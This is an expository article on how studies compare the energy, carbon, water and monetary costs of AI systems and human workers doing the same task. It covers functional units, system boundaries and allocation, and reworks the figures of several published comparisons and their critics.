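# Comparing the Resource Costs of AI and Human Labour on the Same Task

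## What is compared, and in what units

Comparisons of the resource costs of AI and human labour estimate how much energy, equipment, water and money an AI system and a person each use to do the same task. Published results differ widely. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page of text than a human writer. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) found that programming with an AI model's help emits about 33 times more than programming by hand.

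The two studies differ more in what they count for the human than in what they count for the AI. Both count the electricity each AI query uses and a share of the model's training, and they arrive at nearly the same figure, a little over 2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per query. For a human writer, Tomlinson and colleagues count everything an average US resident emits in an hour, about 1,700 grams. Cheung and colleagues count only the electricity a programmer's laptop uses, about 1 gram an hour.

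### The page, the boundary and the share

Life cycle assessment is the established method for adding up what a product uses, from raw material to disposal. Its international standard is ISO 14040, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management* (2009). Three of its terms recur in disputes about AI and human work.

The functional unit is the fixed piece of output that both sides must deliver. In the standard's example, an analyst compares paper towels with a hot-air dryer by the number of pairs of hands dried, then works out how much paper or hot air one pair needs. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) uses one 500-word page as its unit. A person writing 300 words an hour needs 1.67 hours to produce the page, while a language model must generate about 667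 tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text.

The unit must specify quality as well as length. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) describes a functional unit as a function delivered at a desired level of performance, so the page must also be good enough to use. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for differences in quality between human and machine text, so their ratios hold only where a reader would accept either page. Tomlinson and colleagues count 250 words as a page, so their grams per page must be doubled before they can be compared with figures for 500 words.

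There is no agreed unit for measuring the resource cost of AI on its own. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes emissions per million tokens, which is practical for a company that already tracks tokens on its bills. But this unit works poorly for comparing AI with a person, because a rejected draft can contain as many tokens as an accepted one.

The system boundary is the list of what counts as part of producing the page. The current definition, in ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), bases it on criteria for which processes belong to the system under study. It might include the writer's laptop but not the drive to work. The standard lets analysts leave out items too small to change the conclusion, but the omissions in this field are often large. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, point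 to estimates of AI's water use that differ by orders of magnitude, partly because some include the water that power stations use and others do not.

Allocation is the rule that assigns a share of a common cost to one task. Carlos Baquero gives an example in CACM's *The Energy Footprint of Humans and Large Language Models*. Electricity use in the United States is about 12,500 kilowatt-hours per person per year, which is 1.4 kilowatt-hours per hour if it is spread over the whole year, or about 6 if it is spread over 260 eight-hour working days. The choice between these rules changes the electricity assigned to an hour of work by a factor of about four.

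### Energy, carbon, water and money

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. Power multiplied by time gives energy, so a 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 megajoules (MJ), in an hour. Cheung and colleagues assume that a laptop draws about 4 watts, which comes to 0.007 kWh over the 1.67 hours a person takes to write a page. Ren and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, uses 0.0195 kWh, or 0.07 MJ, for the same page.

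Kilowatt-hours of fuel and electricity can't be added directly. Primary energy is the energy in crude oil, gas, coal and other sources before conversion. A power station that burns fuel loses much of the heat when generating electricity, so each kWh it supplies to a socket takes more than one kWh of primary energy. Adding the kWh in a commuter's petrol to the kWh on an electricity meter mixes energy measured before that loss with energy measured after it. Under ISO 14040, analysts should account for the fuels used to produce each energy flow and the efficiency of conversion and distribution.

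The result can depend heavily on which energy is counted. Ren and colleagues divide the person's resource use by the AI's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI uses less. If the person's energy use is taken to be an average US resident's household electricity, 4,437 kWh a year, the ratio for a page is 44, the figure Ren and colleagues use. If it is taken to be all primary energy per resident, 88,200 kWh a year, the ratio is about 860. But this larger ratio compares the person's use of fuel with the model's use of electricity. If power stations turned 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, the model would need about 0.049 kWh of fuel per page, and the ratio would fall to roughly 345.

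Emissions are measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as the actual mix of gases. For electricity, they equal the energy used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the supply, so a ratio in CO2e depends partly on the power grids involved. Ren and colleagues use 390 grams per kWh for the United States, which gives 7.6 grams for running the model on one page. Their figure for India, 716 grams per kWh, would give 14 grams for the same page, and the 217 grams per kWh that Cheung and colleagues take from British data would give about 4 grams.

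Water figures, in litres, should refer to water consumed, meaning water that evaporates and does not return to its source. Most of the water a household draws returns through the drain. Ren and colleagues put US domestic use at about 310 litres per person per day withdrawn and 43 consumed, so comparing household withdrawals with a data centre's consumption would inflate the human figure about sevenfold. They attribute 70 millilitres to running the model for one page, of which about 61 evaporate in generating the electricity rather than at the data centre.

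A comparison in dollars can cover nearly everything, including labour, but prices also reflect profit margins and discounts. Ren and colleagues warn that OpenAI may be subsidising its prices heavily to attract users. If so, a ratio in dollars could change without any change in the electricity or equipment used.

### What goes on each side of the account

For AI, the most obvious item is inference, which means running a trained model to produce an output. Ren and colleagues put it at about 0.017 kWh of server energy per page. Cooling and other data-centre overhead add 17 percent at an efficient US site, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* would also count idle and reserve capacity. The model must first be trained, and Baquero cites an estimate of 1,287,000 kWh for GPT-3, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. Equipment also has an embodied cost, which is the energy, emissions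 or money that go into making, delivering and disposing of it. Reliable data on this are scarce, and Ren and colleagues simply doubled the operating carbon and water to cover it. Maintenance includes repairs, spare parts and the staff who keep the service running. Tomlinson and colleagues left out the engineers and other personnel who worked on the AI, and compared this to leaving out the human writer's parents.

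Human checking is easy to overlook because it happens outside the data centre. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the cost of handing a task to AI as the sum of execution, verification and correction. Using AI also takes human time before any checking begins. By Tomlinson and colleagues' method, a US resident who spends a minute writing a query and four seconds waiting for the answer accounts for 30 grams of CO2e, about 15 times the AI's own emissions.

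The resources counted for a person start with metabolism, which Baquero puts at about 0.12 kWh per hour of writing. Tools come next. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that a laptop draws 75 watts, while Cheung and colleagues assume about 4. The workplace needs heat and light, commuting needs fuel, and the household uses energy whether or not its members are at work. Upbringing and education correspond loosely to a model's training, and Baquero estimates that a 20-year-old raised in the United States has used close to 250,000 kWh of electricity. The last item is pay, together with the employer's overhead for benefits, payroll taxes and management.

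These items should not all be added together, because some overlap. The wage already covers the worker's food, rent and travel, so an account in dollars that includes the wage should not count the household separately. An account in kWh does not include the wage, so its author must decide whether to include the household. Energy items can also overlap. Ren and colleagues left out the writer's computer because household electricity might already include it. On the AI side, the price a company pays per token is meant to cover the provider's spending on electricity, chips and training, so adding these to the price would count them twice.

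A fair comparison must also count similar items the same way for the AI and the human. Ren and colleagues left the model's training out of their explicit count, so they left out the writer's education too. Tomlinson and colleagues included training but not education, which lowers their human-to-AI ratio.

### The cost of an accepted task

Two published formulas supply most of what a general one needs. Fernandez and colleagues add up the cost of one inference, a share of the hardware's manufacture in proportion to the time used, and the cost of training and experiments divided by the number of inferences the model performs in its lifetime. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it gives a correct answer. With checking added, the two combine into:

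AI cost per accepted task = (running cost per attempt + training cost / lifetime attempts + equipment share + checking cost) / success rate

or, in symbols,

C = (r + T/N + e + k) / s

Here r is the running cost of an attempt, including cooling and maintenance, T is the cost of training, and N is the number of attempts over the model's life. The equipment share is e, the cost of checking one attempt is k, and the share of attempts that meet the standard is s. T/N is the amortised training cost per attempt, and dividing it by s gives the training cost per accepted task. The formula works in any unit, provided every term uses the same one.

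This example uses invented numbers. Suppose each attempt at a page costs $0.05 to run. Training cost $1 million, which adds $0.01 per attempt when spread over the 100 million attempts the model will make. Equipment adds $0.02 and a person's brief check adds $0.40, so one attempt costs $0.48. If 80 percent of attempts pass, each accepted page takes 1.25 attempts on average and costs $0.60. That is twelve times the running cost, mostly because of the human check. If a human-written page costs $12, the human-to-AI cost ratio is 20. Counting only the running cost would give a ratio of 240. Doubling the training cost would add just over a cent to the cost of an accepted page, while halving the success rate would double that cost.

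If a person repairs each failed page for $5, instead of the AI retrying it, the cost per accepted page is $0.48 plus a fifth of $5, or $1.48. Human work sometimes fails too, so its cost should also be divided by its success rate. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is almost always right, so the cost per correct answer is roughly the cost of the expert's labour.

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that this assumption fails when some tasks are harder than others. If half the tasks succeed 90 percent of the time and half succeed 10 percent of the time, one attempt at each completes half of them, or one task for every two attempts. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, so retrying each of them once raises completion only to 59 percent. That brings the total to about 2.5 attempts per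 completed task, while the simple formula still gives two.

### Average or marginal, attributional or consequential

Average cost is total cost divided by the number of tasks. Marginal cost is the change in total cost when one more task is done. In the invented example, the average is $0.60 a page, but once the company has paid for training and has spare equipment, one more accepted page adds only the cost of running and checking, about $0.56. Marginal cost can also be much higher than average cost. Huang replayed recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 software tasks and found that allowing up to four attempts gave an average cost of $1.32 per completed task, while each additional completion from the fourth attempt cost about $10.14.

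*Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) describes a parallel distinction in life cycle assessment. An attributional assessment estimates what share of the world's existing environmental burdens belongs to a product. It uses average data and allocates shared burdens among products. This approach assigns the writer's page 1.67 hours' worth of a year's household electricity.

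A consequential assessment estimates how total burdens change because of a decision. It ideally uses marginal data and follows effects outside the product's own life cycle. If a firm gives the page to an AI system, the data centre draws some extra electricity, but the writer still heats a home and eats dinner, so the firm's decision may save no more than the energy used by a laptop and part of an office. The assessment also includes what the writer does with the free time and any extra writing that the lower cost encourages. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, regard the direct energy of AI operations as the easiest part to measure. The effects on the wider economy may be much larger, and in their view nobody can know in advance whether these will raise or lower long-term energy use.

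## The view that AI needs far fewer resources than a person

The studies that find AI uses far less energy and water and emits far less carbon than a person are attributional, and their main argument is that AI takes less time. A writer needs an hour or more for a page, and the studies count the writer's home, food and travel for that time. A language model needs only a few seconds on equipment that also serves other users. On this view, very little of a data centre's power goes into any one page, even if the total is enormous.

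### Carbon per page and per picture

Tomlinson and colleagues believed their 2024 study was the first to compare the carbon footprints of AI and people. They took the 15 tonnes of CO2e that the average US resident emits in a year and divided them evenly across every hour, including sleep. They assumed a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a writers' magazine gives as Mark Twain's pace and as typical of authors. At that speed, a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes and accounts for roughly 1,400 grams of CO2e. The average resident of India emits 1.9 tonnes a year, or about 180 grams per page.

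The estimate for ChatGPT starts from an informal online figure of 3.82 tonnes of CO2e a day for 10 million queries, or 0.38 grams per query. Adding a share of the emissions from training brings the total to 2.2 grams. BLOOM, an open model slightly larger than GPT-3, comes to 1.6 grams per query, nearly all of it from running the model. Making and recycling the chips and servers is estimated to add very little.

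They report that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less per page than a US writer and 130 times less than an Indian one. These ratios are higher than the inputs seem to support. Dividing the US writer's 1,400 grams per page by ChatGPT's 2.2 grams per query gives about 640, so a ratio of 1,100 would require each query to yield about 1.7 pages. The corrected ratio for India would be about 80, and ChatGPT would still emit far less than either writer.

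The same study also compares the AI with the writer's computer alone, so the result does not depend on the writer's home or car. By its figures, a laptop drawing 75 watts emits about 27 grams while its owner writes the page, 12 times as much as the AI, and a desktop computer emits 72 grams. But if the laptop draws only the 4 watts that Cheung and colleagues assume, it would emit about 1.4 grams, slightly less than the AI query.

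Tomlinson and colleagues used prices to estimate how long an illustrator spends on a picture. An average project cost $200 and illustrators charged $62.50 an hour, which implies 3.2 hours. They estimated that a US illustrator emits 5,500 grams of CO2e in that time and an Indian one 690. They assumed that the image generator DALL-E 2 emits as much per query as ChatGPT, because both drew on GPT-3. For Midjourney, a rival service, they relied on a remark by its chief executive about the computation each image takes. The top of his range came to 40 seconds on a 400-watt chip, or about 1.9 grams. By these estimates, the AI systems emit 310 to 2,900 times less per image than the illustrators. The Midjourney figure excludes emissions from training, and neither AI figure comes from a measurement of the service itself.

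The paper's comparison assumes that the AI's text is good enough for its purpose, and it leaves out revision because writers revise their drafts with or without AI. Tomlinson and colleagues note that AI at the time could not write an original, heavily referenced article on a niche scientific topic, so the resources it would need for that task were effectively infinite. They also warn that demand could multiply if generating content takes so few resources, for example if every book, film and worksheet were tailored to each individual. They recommend that people and AI work together, and they wrote the paper that way, editing an AI draft until none of the AI's text was recognisable.

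### Energy, water and money for the same page

Three of the four researchers behind that study wrote a second one with Shaolei Ren, who had worked on AI's water use. The two papers are therefore not independent, although the second counts the person's resource use more narrowly and uses a different model. Ren and colleagues compared the resources a human writer and Llama-3-70B use to produce a 500-word page, then repeated the comparison with Gemma-2B-it, a Google model small enough to run on a phone.

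| Resource per page | Llama-3-70B | US writer | Ratio, US | Ratio, India | Gemma ratio, US | Gemma ratio, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.020 kWh | 0.85 kWh | 44 | 3.4 | 3,500 | 280 |
| Carbon dioxide | 15 g | 800 g | 53 | 13 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Water consumed | 0.14 litres | 5.7 litres | 40 | 9.1 | 3,300 | 760 |
| Money | $0.08 | $12.08 | 150 | 16 | 1,200 | 130 |

The writer's water use is the sum of about 3 litres consumed at home and 2.67 litres evaporated in generating the 0.85 kWh of household electricity. Ren and colleagues calculated the writer's cost by multiplying the writing time by the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Because Llama and Gemma are free to download, they used OpenAI's prices for the AI cost: $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4-32k in place of Llama, and $15 for GPT-4o in place of Gemma. The cost ratios therefore describe different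 models from the energy ratios.

Ren and colleagues call a choice conservative when it lowers the human-to-AI ratio. On the human side, they left out the energy people use at work and in transport, the writer's computer, and any pay above the minimum wage. On the AI side, they used the most expensive model OpenAI sold in May 2024. They also doubled the model's operating carbon and water to cover equipment, which is conservative because they cite estimates that manufacturing makes up only about 10 to 30 percent of a server's footprint. Some of these choices change the ratio a lot. Counting all of a US resident's carbon dioxide emissions, 14.1 tonnes per year, would raise the writer's emissions per page from 800 to 2,700 grams and the ratio from 53 to about 177.

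But the boundary is narrower in some rows than in others. The energy figure covers only household electricity, while the carbon figure covers emissions from all US electricity generation, including power for offices and factories. If the carbon figure also covered only household electricity, the writer's page would account for about 330 grams and the ratio would fall to 22. The carbon ratio for India has a similar problem, because it compares an Indian writer with a model running on US electricity. If the model ran on India's grid, generating its page would emit about 28 grams, after the same doubling, and the ratio would be about 7.

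India is also where AI's energy advantage is smallest. Ren and colleagues warn that larger models may use more energy than a person, especially one in India. Llama-3.1-405B, their example of a larger model, has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama-3-70B (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). If energy use rose in proportion, writing a page would take the larger model about 0.11 kWh, compared with the 0.066 kWh they assign to the Indian writer.

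The Gemma results point the other way. Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 test prompts on a single chip and measured about 0.0002 kWh per 500-word response, roughly 1 percent of the energy Llama used. The resulting human-to-AI ratios are in the thousands, but they are meaningful only if readers would accept a page from such a small model.

### A whole week's energy in forty working hours

The 2026 preprint *Per-task energy and water demands of artificial intelligence inference* reports much larger ratios because it assigns far more energy to each hour of work. It begins with an energy budget for a representative working adult in the United States, expressed as continuous power:

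| Use | Watts |
|---|---|
| Car | 1,563 |
| Air travel | 1,553 |
| Food | 1,200 |
| Consumer goods | 850 |
| Gas at home | 803 |
| Electricity at home | 548 |
| Water and infrastructure | 150 |
| Total | 6,666 |

(The rows add to 6,667 because of rounding.) The preprint then assigns the energy for the whole 168-hour week to the 2,400 minutes of a 40-hour working week:

6,666 W × 168 h / 2,400 min = 467 Wh per working minute

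An hour of work therefore accounts for 28 kWh, about 55 times the 0.51 kWh that Ren and colleagues assign to it. Counting more energy uses makes the figure about 13 times larger, and attributing the energy used during nights, evenings and weekends to working hours multiplies it by another 4.2.

The preprint puts AI's energy use at 1.5 Wh for a minute of text generation and 2.9 Wh for an image. It compares these figures with a human task of 100 minutes, which takes nearly 47 kWh at 467 Wh a minute. The human-to-AI ratio is then about 31,000 for text and 16,000 for an image. This ratio depends as much on the length of the human task as on the energy budget. If a person could match the AI's minute of work in one minute, the ratio for text would be 311.

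The water ratio is even larger. The preprint starts from a US water footprint of 7,786 litres per person per day, which includes the water used to produce food and goods, while Ren and colleagues start from 43 litres consumed at home. Assigning the larger figure to working time in the same way as the energy gives 2,271 litres for a 100-minute task, compared with 4.6 millilitres for a minute of AI text, a ratio of nearly 500,000. The preprint also reports an alternative estimate of the footprint, which would lower the ratio by about 12 percent.

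Some of the inputs are typical of a heavy consumer. The air travel is 20,000 miles a year, about four return trips between New York and Los Angeles, and the home electricity is more than twice the California average the preprint gives. Also, most of the person's energy budget is fuel, whereas the AI's energy is electricity. Correcting these points would still leave the ratio far above 1. Removing all the flights, for instance, would lower it by less than a quarter.

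### Counting only the body, or only the office

AI can also use fewer resources than a person when the comparison counts much less of what the person uses. In his article for CACM, Carlos Baquero counted only the energy used by the writer's body. He assumed that a person takes an hour to write 250 words, during which the body uses 0.12 kWh. Llama 65B, an earlier Meta model, needs about 333 tokens for the same text at roughly 4 joules each, or 0.00037 kWh, so the person uses more than 300 times as much energy. His figure for the model is low, however. Ren and colleagues estimated the energy a model of similar size needs for a 500-word page. Halving their estimate to match 250 words gives about 26 times Baquero's figure, which would reduce the ratio to around 12.

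In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) present a system that uses AI to extract data from invoices and sends doubtful cases to a person. They estimated the resources needed to process 100,000 invoices a year in three ways, and included the people who check the doubtful cases. For each employee, they counted 3.5 kilograms of CO2e per working day for commuting, heating, cooling and office equipment, but nothing for the employee's home or food.

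| Method | Full-time staff | Accuracy | CO2e per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 23 | 95% | 177 g |
| AI only | 4 | 85% | 31 g |
| AI with human review | 7 | 98.5% | 54 g |

AI with human review cuts emissions and energy use by 69 percent and water use by 63 percent. The human-to-AI ratio for emissions is about 3.3. The AI itself uses about 150 kWh a year, or 1 percent of the reviewed system's energy, based on two queries per invoice at 0.5 Wh each plus data-centre overhead. Nearly all the saving comes from reducing staff from 23 to 7.

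The result therefore depends on the staffing estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the working times in the same paper. Gosmar and Zenezini put manual processing at about 120 seconds per invoice. At that speed, 100,000 invoices would occupy about two full-time workers, yet they assign 20 people to data entry and validation and three more to supervision, training and audits. They say the staffing includes overhead beyond the direct work. The 98.5 percent accuracy figure comes from a test on 100 documents, and the annual figures are projected from a deployment that had handled 955.

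### Altman on training people

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for this view in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. He objected that critics compare the energy needed to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, as quoted in Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026). He counted 20 years of life and food as part of that training, along with the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. In his view, the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model needs to answer a question and the energy a person needs. Measured that way, he said, "probably AI has already caught up on an energy efficiency basis".

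Altman's remarks contain two proposals. The first is to count a person's upbringing as training, in which case a full account should include it along with the model's training. Baquero attempts this in electricity in a CACM article, and finds that training Llama 3 took about as much as raising two people in the United States to the age of 20. The second, which Altman calls fair, is to leave training out on both sides, as Ren and colleagues did.

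Altman gave no figure for the person, but his second proposal is easy to test. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a June 2025 blog post in which Altman put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. At Baquero's figure of 0.12 kWh an hour, a human body uses that much in about ten seconds. Few people could read a question and write a useful answer in that time, so Altman's claim is plausible for short questions that the model gets right at the first attempt. But his figure predates GPT-5, and a long answer or an image can take much more energy.

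He did not extend the argument to AI's total energy use, which, according to Business Today, he accepted as a fair concern because "the world is now using so much AI". He called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind and solar power. He dismissed a claim that each query uses 17 gallons of water, and said that OpenAI no longer relies on evaporative cooling. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an industry report that 56 percent of data centres worldwide still use it in some form. Ren and colleagues attribute nearly seven-eighths of a model's operating water to electricity generation, so by their accounting, ending evaporative cooling would leave most of the water use in place.

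### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models have replaced those in the 2024 studies, and a simple query appears to use less energy than it did. According to Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots*, Google estimates that its Gemini chatbot uses 0.24 Wh and emits 0.03 grams of CO2e for a median-length text query. Those emissions are about a thirteenth of the 0.38 grams that Tomlinson and colleagues used for running ChatGPT. Part of the difference comes from the electricity supply, since Google's figures work out to 125 grams per kWh, about a third of the US average that Ren and colleagues used.

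People now also give AI much longer tasks, which can take far more energy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports the hours of human work that AI saves per megajoule of energy, using five tasks from each of a range of occupations. For editors the figure is 10.49 hours, or about 0.026 kWh per hour saved. For supervisors of office staff it is 0.18 hours, or about 1.5 kWh per hour saved. If each hour of human work is counted as using 0.51 kWh of household electricity, as in the study by Ren and colleagues, the human-to-AI ratio is about 19 for the editors' tasks and 0.33 for the supervisors', where AI uses three times as much energy as the person. At the preprint's figure of 28 kWh an hour, AI would use less energy than the person in both cases.

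### An average footprint and a single attempt

Most of these comparisons assign the worker an average footprint, so two writers who produce the same page at the same speed get the same footprint, even if one flies every month and the other never flies. A writer who moves from India to the United States is counted as emitting almost eight times as much carbon per page, even if the way they write stays the same. Ren and colleagues defend the method by arguing that an employer in effect rents part of a person's life.

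Except for the invoice study, the comparisons that specify a task also assume that a single AI attempt matches the person's finished work. This matters little for the largest ratios. If only one draft in ten were acceptable, the preprint's ratio of 31,000 would still be 3,100. The assumption matters much more for the cautious estimates, where four attempts at a page would cancel Llama-3-70B's energy advantage over an Indian writer. Checking also takes a person's time, which should carry the same footprint per hour as writing. At 0.51 kWh an hour, two minutes of a US resident's reading accounts for almost as much energy as the model used to write the page, and a ten-minute check would lower the ratio from 44 to about 8.

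## The view that AI needs more, or that the comparison is unsound

Unlike the studies above, Cheung and colleagues counted the AI's repeated attempts and assigned the programmer only the electricity that programming used. They found the reverse of the earlier results, with programming with an AI model's help emitting, on average, 32.72 times as much carbon as programming by hand. Most other critics don't claim that AI uses more than a person, but object that the studies favouring AI count things unrelated to the work, or that nobody should treat a person's life as a cost of production.

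### Twelve programming problems

Cheung and colleagues took 12 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website that automatically tests submissions. For the AI-assisted route, they gave each problem to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and allowed up to five queries. If those failed, a person supplied a hint and the model tried again. The functional unit is clearer here than in the writing studies because a program either passes the tests or fails them.

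The energy estimate for the manual route includes a laptop drawing about 4 watts and the electricity needed to run the code. The estimate for the AI uses 0.011 kWh per query. No power meters were used, so each total is a working time or a number of queries multiplied by an assumed rate.

Those two rates largely decide the result. A 4-watt laptop takes 2.75 hours to use 0.011 kWh, so the AI-assisted route uses more electricity on almost any problem that a person can solve faster than that, even if the model's first answer is correct. Cheung and colleagues also report that the gap widens as problems get harder. This is true in grams, because harder problems take more electricity on both routes, but the ratio between the routes doesn't rise with difficulty.

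The Codeforces study's figure of 0.011 kWh (11 Wh) per query is high by current standards. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI energy use per task. One from 2023 put a ChatGPT request at about 3 Wh, more than ten times Google's 0.24 Wh for Gemini. If each query in the Codeforces study had used 0.24 Wh, the two routes would have emitted roughly similar amounts. This comparison somewhat favours the AI, since Google's figure excludes training and a contest problem probably needs a longer answer than the median query. *TokWatt* gives a central value of 4.7 Wh for an answer from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. At 4.7 Wh per query, the AI-assisted route would have emitted about 14 times as much as the other, although a reasoning model would probably have needed fewer attempts.

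The assumption about the laptop matters just as much. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (Gosmar, Pallotta and Zenezini, 2025) assumes that an office laptop draws 60 watts, fifteen times as much. The table shows how long a person would have to work to use as much electricity as the AI does. The last column uses Ren and colleagues' figure for a US resident's household electricity use, 0.51 kWh an hour.

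| AI use | Energy | Laptop at 4 W | Laptop at 60 W | US household electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query in the Codeforces study | 11 Wh | 2 h 45 min | 11 min | 78 s |
| Median Gemini text query | 0.24 Wh | 3.6 min | 14 s | 1.7 s |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1 h 10 min | 4.7 min | 33 s |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 37.5 h | 2.5 h | 18 min |

A coding agent calls a model many times during one task. If its user works on a laptop that draws 4 watts, the agent would have to save them nearly a full working week to reduce overall energy use.

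The occupational figures in *Joules-to-GDP* allow a similar check on longer office tasks. Even if only a computer's energy is counted for the person, the result depends on the computer and the job. For each hour of human work it saves, AI uses about 11 Wh for general and operations managers, one of the better results, and about 185 Wh for lawyers. A 4-watt laptop would use less than the AI in both cases, while a 60-watt laptop would use more than the AI on the managers' tasks and about a third as much on the lawyers'.

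### Holidays, home heating and discarded drafts

The dispute over Tomlinson and colleagues' method began before their paper passed peer review. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a chart from the preprint and wrote that generative AI emits three to four orders of magnitude less than manual work, or 1,000 to 10,000 times less. But the preprint's ratios for text and images ranged from 130 to 2,900.

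Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that nobody can take a person's total footprint and attribute it to their profession. "You can't compare humans to objects," Luccioni added, as quoted in VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* The first objection does not quite fit the study by Tomlinson and colleagues, which assigned the writer only the footprint of the hours spent writing, although the figure for each hour includes a share of everything the person does. The objection better fits the 2026 preprint on per-task energy, which assigns the whole week's energy use to working hours.

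Luccioni also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT was, where it ran or how much energy it used, and argued that a carbon estimate is impossible without such data. More is known now, but much of the evidence is still indirect. Of the 134 estimates Bahi collected, 98 come from models of energy use and 22 from measurements.

Stefan Pauliuk, an industrial ecologist, criticised the published paper in more detail in a 2024 post for the International Society for Industrial Ecology, *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. Pauliuk considers the largest flaw to be dividing a person's annual footprint by time. The annual figure includes holiday travel, home heating and cooling, and public services, none of which is an input to writing. He would accept this method for food, but for buildings he would count only the office space the writer uses.

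Pauliuk also objected to the functional unit. He argued that because AI text is cheap, people generate many drafts and pick one, so several AI drafts replace a single human page. The human writing speed, by contrast, comes from longer periods of work that already include corrections. He added that the account of the AI's equipment should cover memory, network switches, cooling and buildings, not just the main processors.

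Even with these corrections, he expected AI to perform much better than a person per unit of output, because it is "a highly efficient machine" built for that purpose. He objected that the paper neither defined the two systems properly nor justified comparing them, and that people could use its headline to play down the impact of AI.

The numbers mostly support his expectation. Dividing the paper's own inputs gave a human-to-AI ratio of about 640 for a US writer, which would still be 64 if each accepted page took ten drafts. Leaving equipment out of the AI estimate has a smaller effect. In Google's measurements, the AI chips used 58 percent of the energy per query, so an estimate that covered only the chips would need to be multiplied by about 1.7. The choice of what to count for the person matters far more. If only the writer's 75-watt laptop is counted, the ratio is 12, and a dozen drafts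 per accepted page would eliminate the AI's advantage.

It is harder to establish how many drafts people discard. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) notes that software for running AI agents records whether a run finished, which doesn't show whether it succeeded. The paper proposes dividing energy by the number of successful goals. It also gives an example of how use can grow as prices fall. The price Uber paid per token halved in a year, while its token use rose by 450 percent.

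### Renting part of a person's life

Ren and colleagues defended the method later in 2024. They argue that an employer is effectively "renting a portion of that person's life", typically 40 hours a week, so everything the worker uses during those hours, from commuting to basic bodily functions, counts as part of the labour's resource use. They add that a salary supports the worker's whole life, not just the calories burned while typing, and that environmental accounts should follow the same principle so that corporations can't pass the environmental burden on to others.

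This is partly sound, because a job causes resource use that a laptop's electricity doesn't capture, most clearly through commuting. Pauliuk's point that the method isn't common practice is also weaker than it first appears, because the common practice has little justification. Rugani, Panasiuk and Benetto (2012) observed in *An input–output based framework to evaluate human labour in life cycle assessment* that life cycle assessments usually neglect human labour "without providing any clear arguments".

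But the argument doesn't fit the figures that Ren and colleagues used. If an employer pays for 40 hours of work a week, the relevant resources are those the worker uses during those hours or because of them. Their energy figure is an hourly share of a year's household electricity. It includes electricity used at home outside working hours and leaves out energy used at work and in transport, even though commuting is one of their own examples. The figure therefore suits someone who works from home better than someone who works elsewhere.

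According to the argument from salaries, a job's footprint should include whatever the salary pays for, which means it should also include the worker's evenings and weekends. Assigning all 168 hours of the week to 40 working hours, as the 2026 preprint does, would raise the energy ratio that Ren and colleagues found from 44 to about 185. A pay rise that let the writer fly more often would also increase the footprint of every page, even if the writer worked in the same way. If the household's carbon account already includes its electricity, adding that electricity to the page counts it twice.

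Their principle should also apply to the people whose work AI depends on. Banerjee and Hamza (2026) describe the labour behind systems that companies market as automated, such as labelling images, transcribing audio and filtering violent content. They cite industry reports that about 70,000 people in India worked in data annotation in 2021. If each of them emitted the Indian average of 1.9 tonnes of CO2e a year, and 40 of every 168 hours counted as work, their working time would account for about 32,000 tonnes a year, compared with the 552 tonnes that Tomlinson and colleagues used for training ChatGPT. The comparison is loose because the annotators worked for many companies and on many systems, but it shows that emissions from the human labour behind AI can be large enough to matter.

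The defence is strongest as an answer to the attributional question of what share of society's existing resource use supports people while they do this work. An employer can't use that share to work out how much energy or carbon they would save by giving the page to an AI system.

### Counting what the job requires

One compromise is to count the travel, workspace and equipment that a job requires, but not the rest of the worker's life. Construction has some precedent for this. *Carbon Libraries*, from the environmental consultancy Circular Ecology, recommends that a building project's carbon account include staff travel and the heating, cooling and electricity for staff working on the project in an office or at home.

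Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice study uses the same consultancy's figure of 3.5 kilograms of CO2e per working day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 440 grams an hour, which is between Tomlinson and colleagues' 1,700 grams and Cheung and colleagues' 1 gram.

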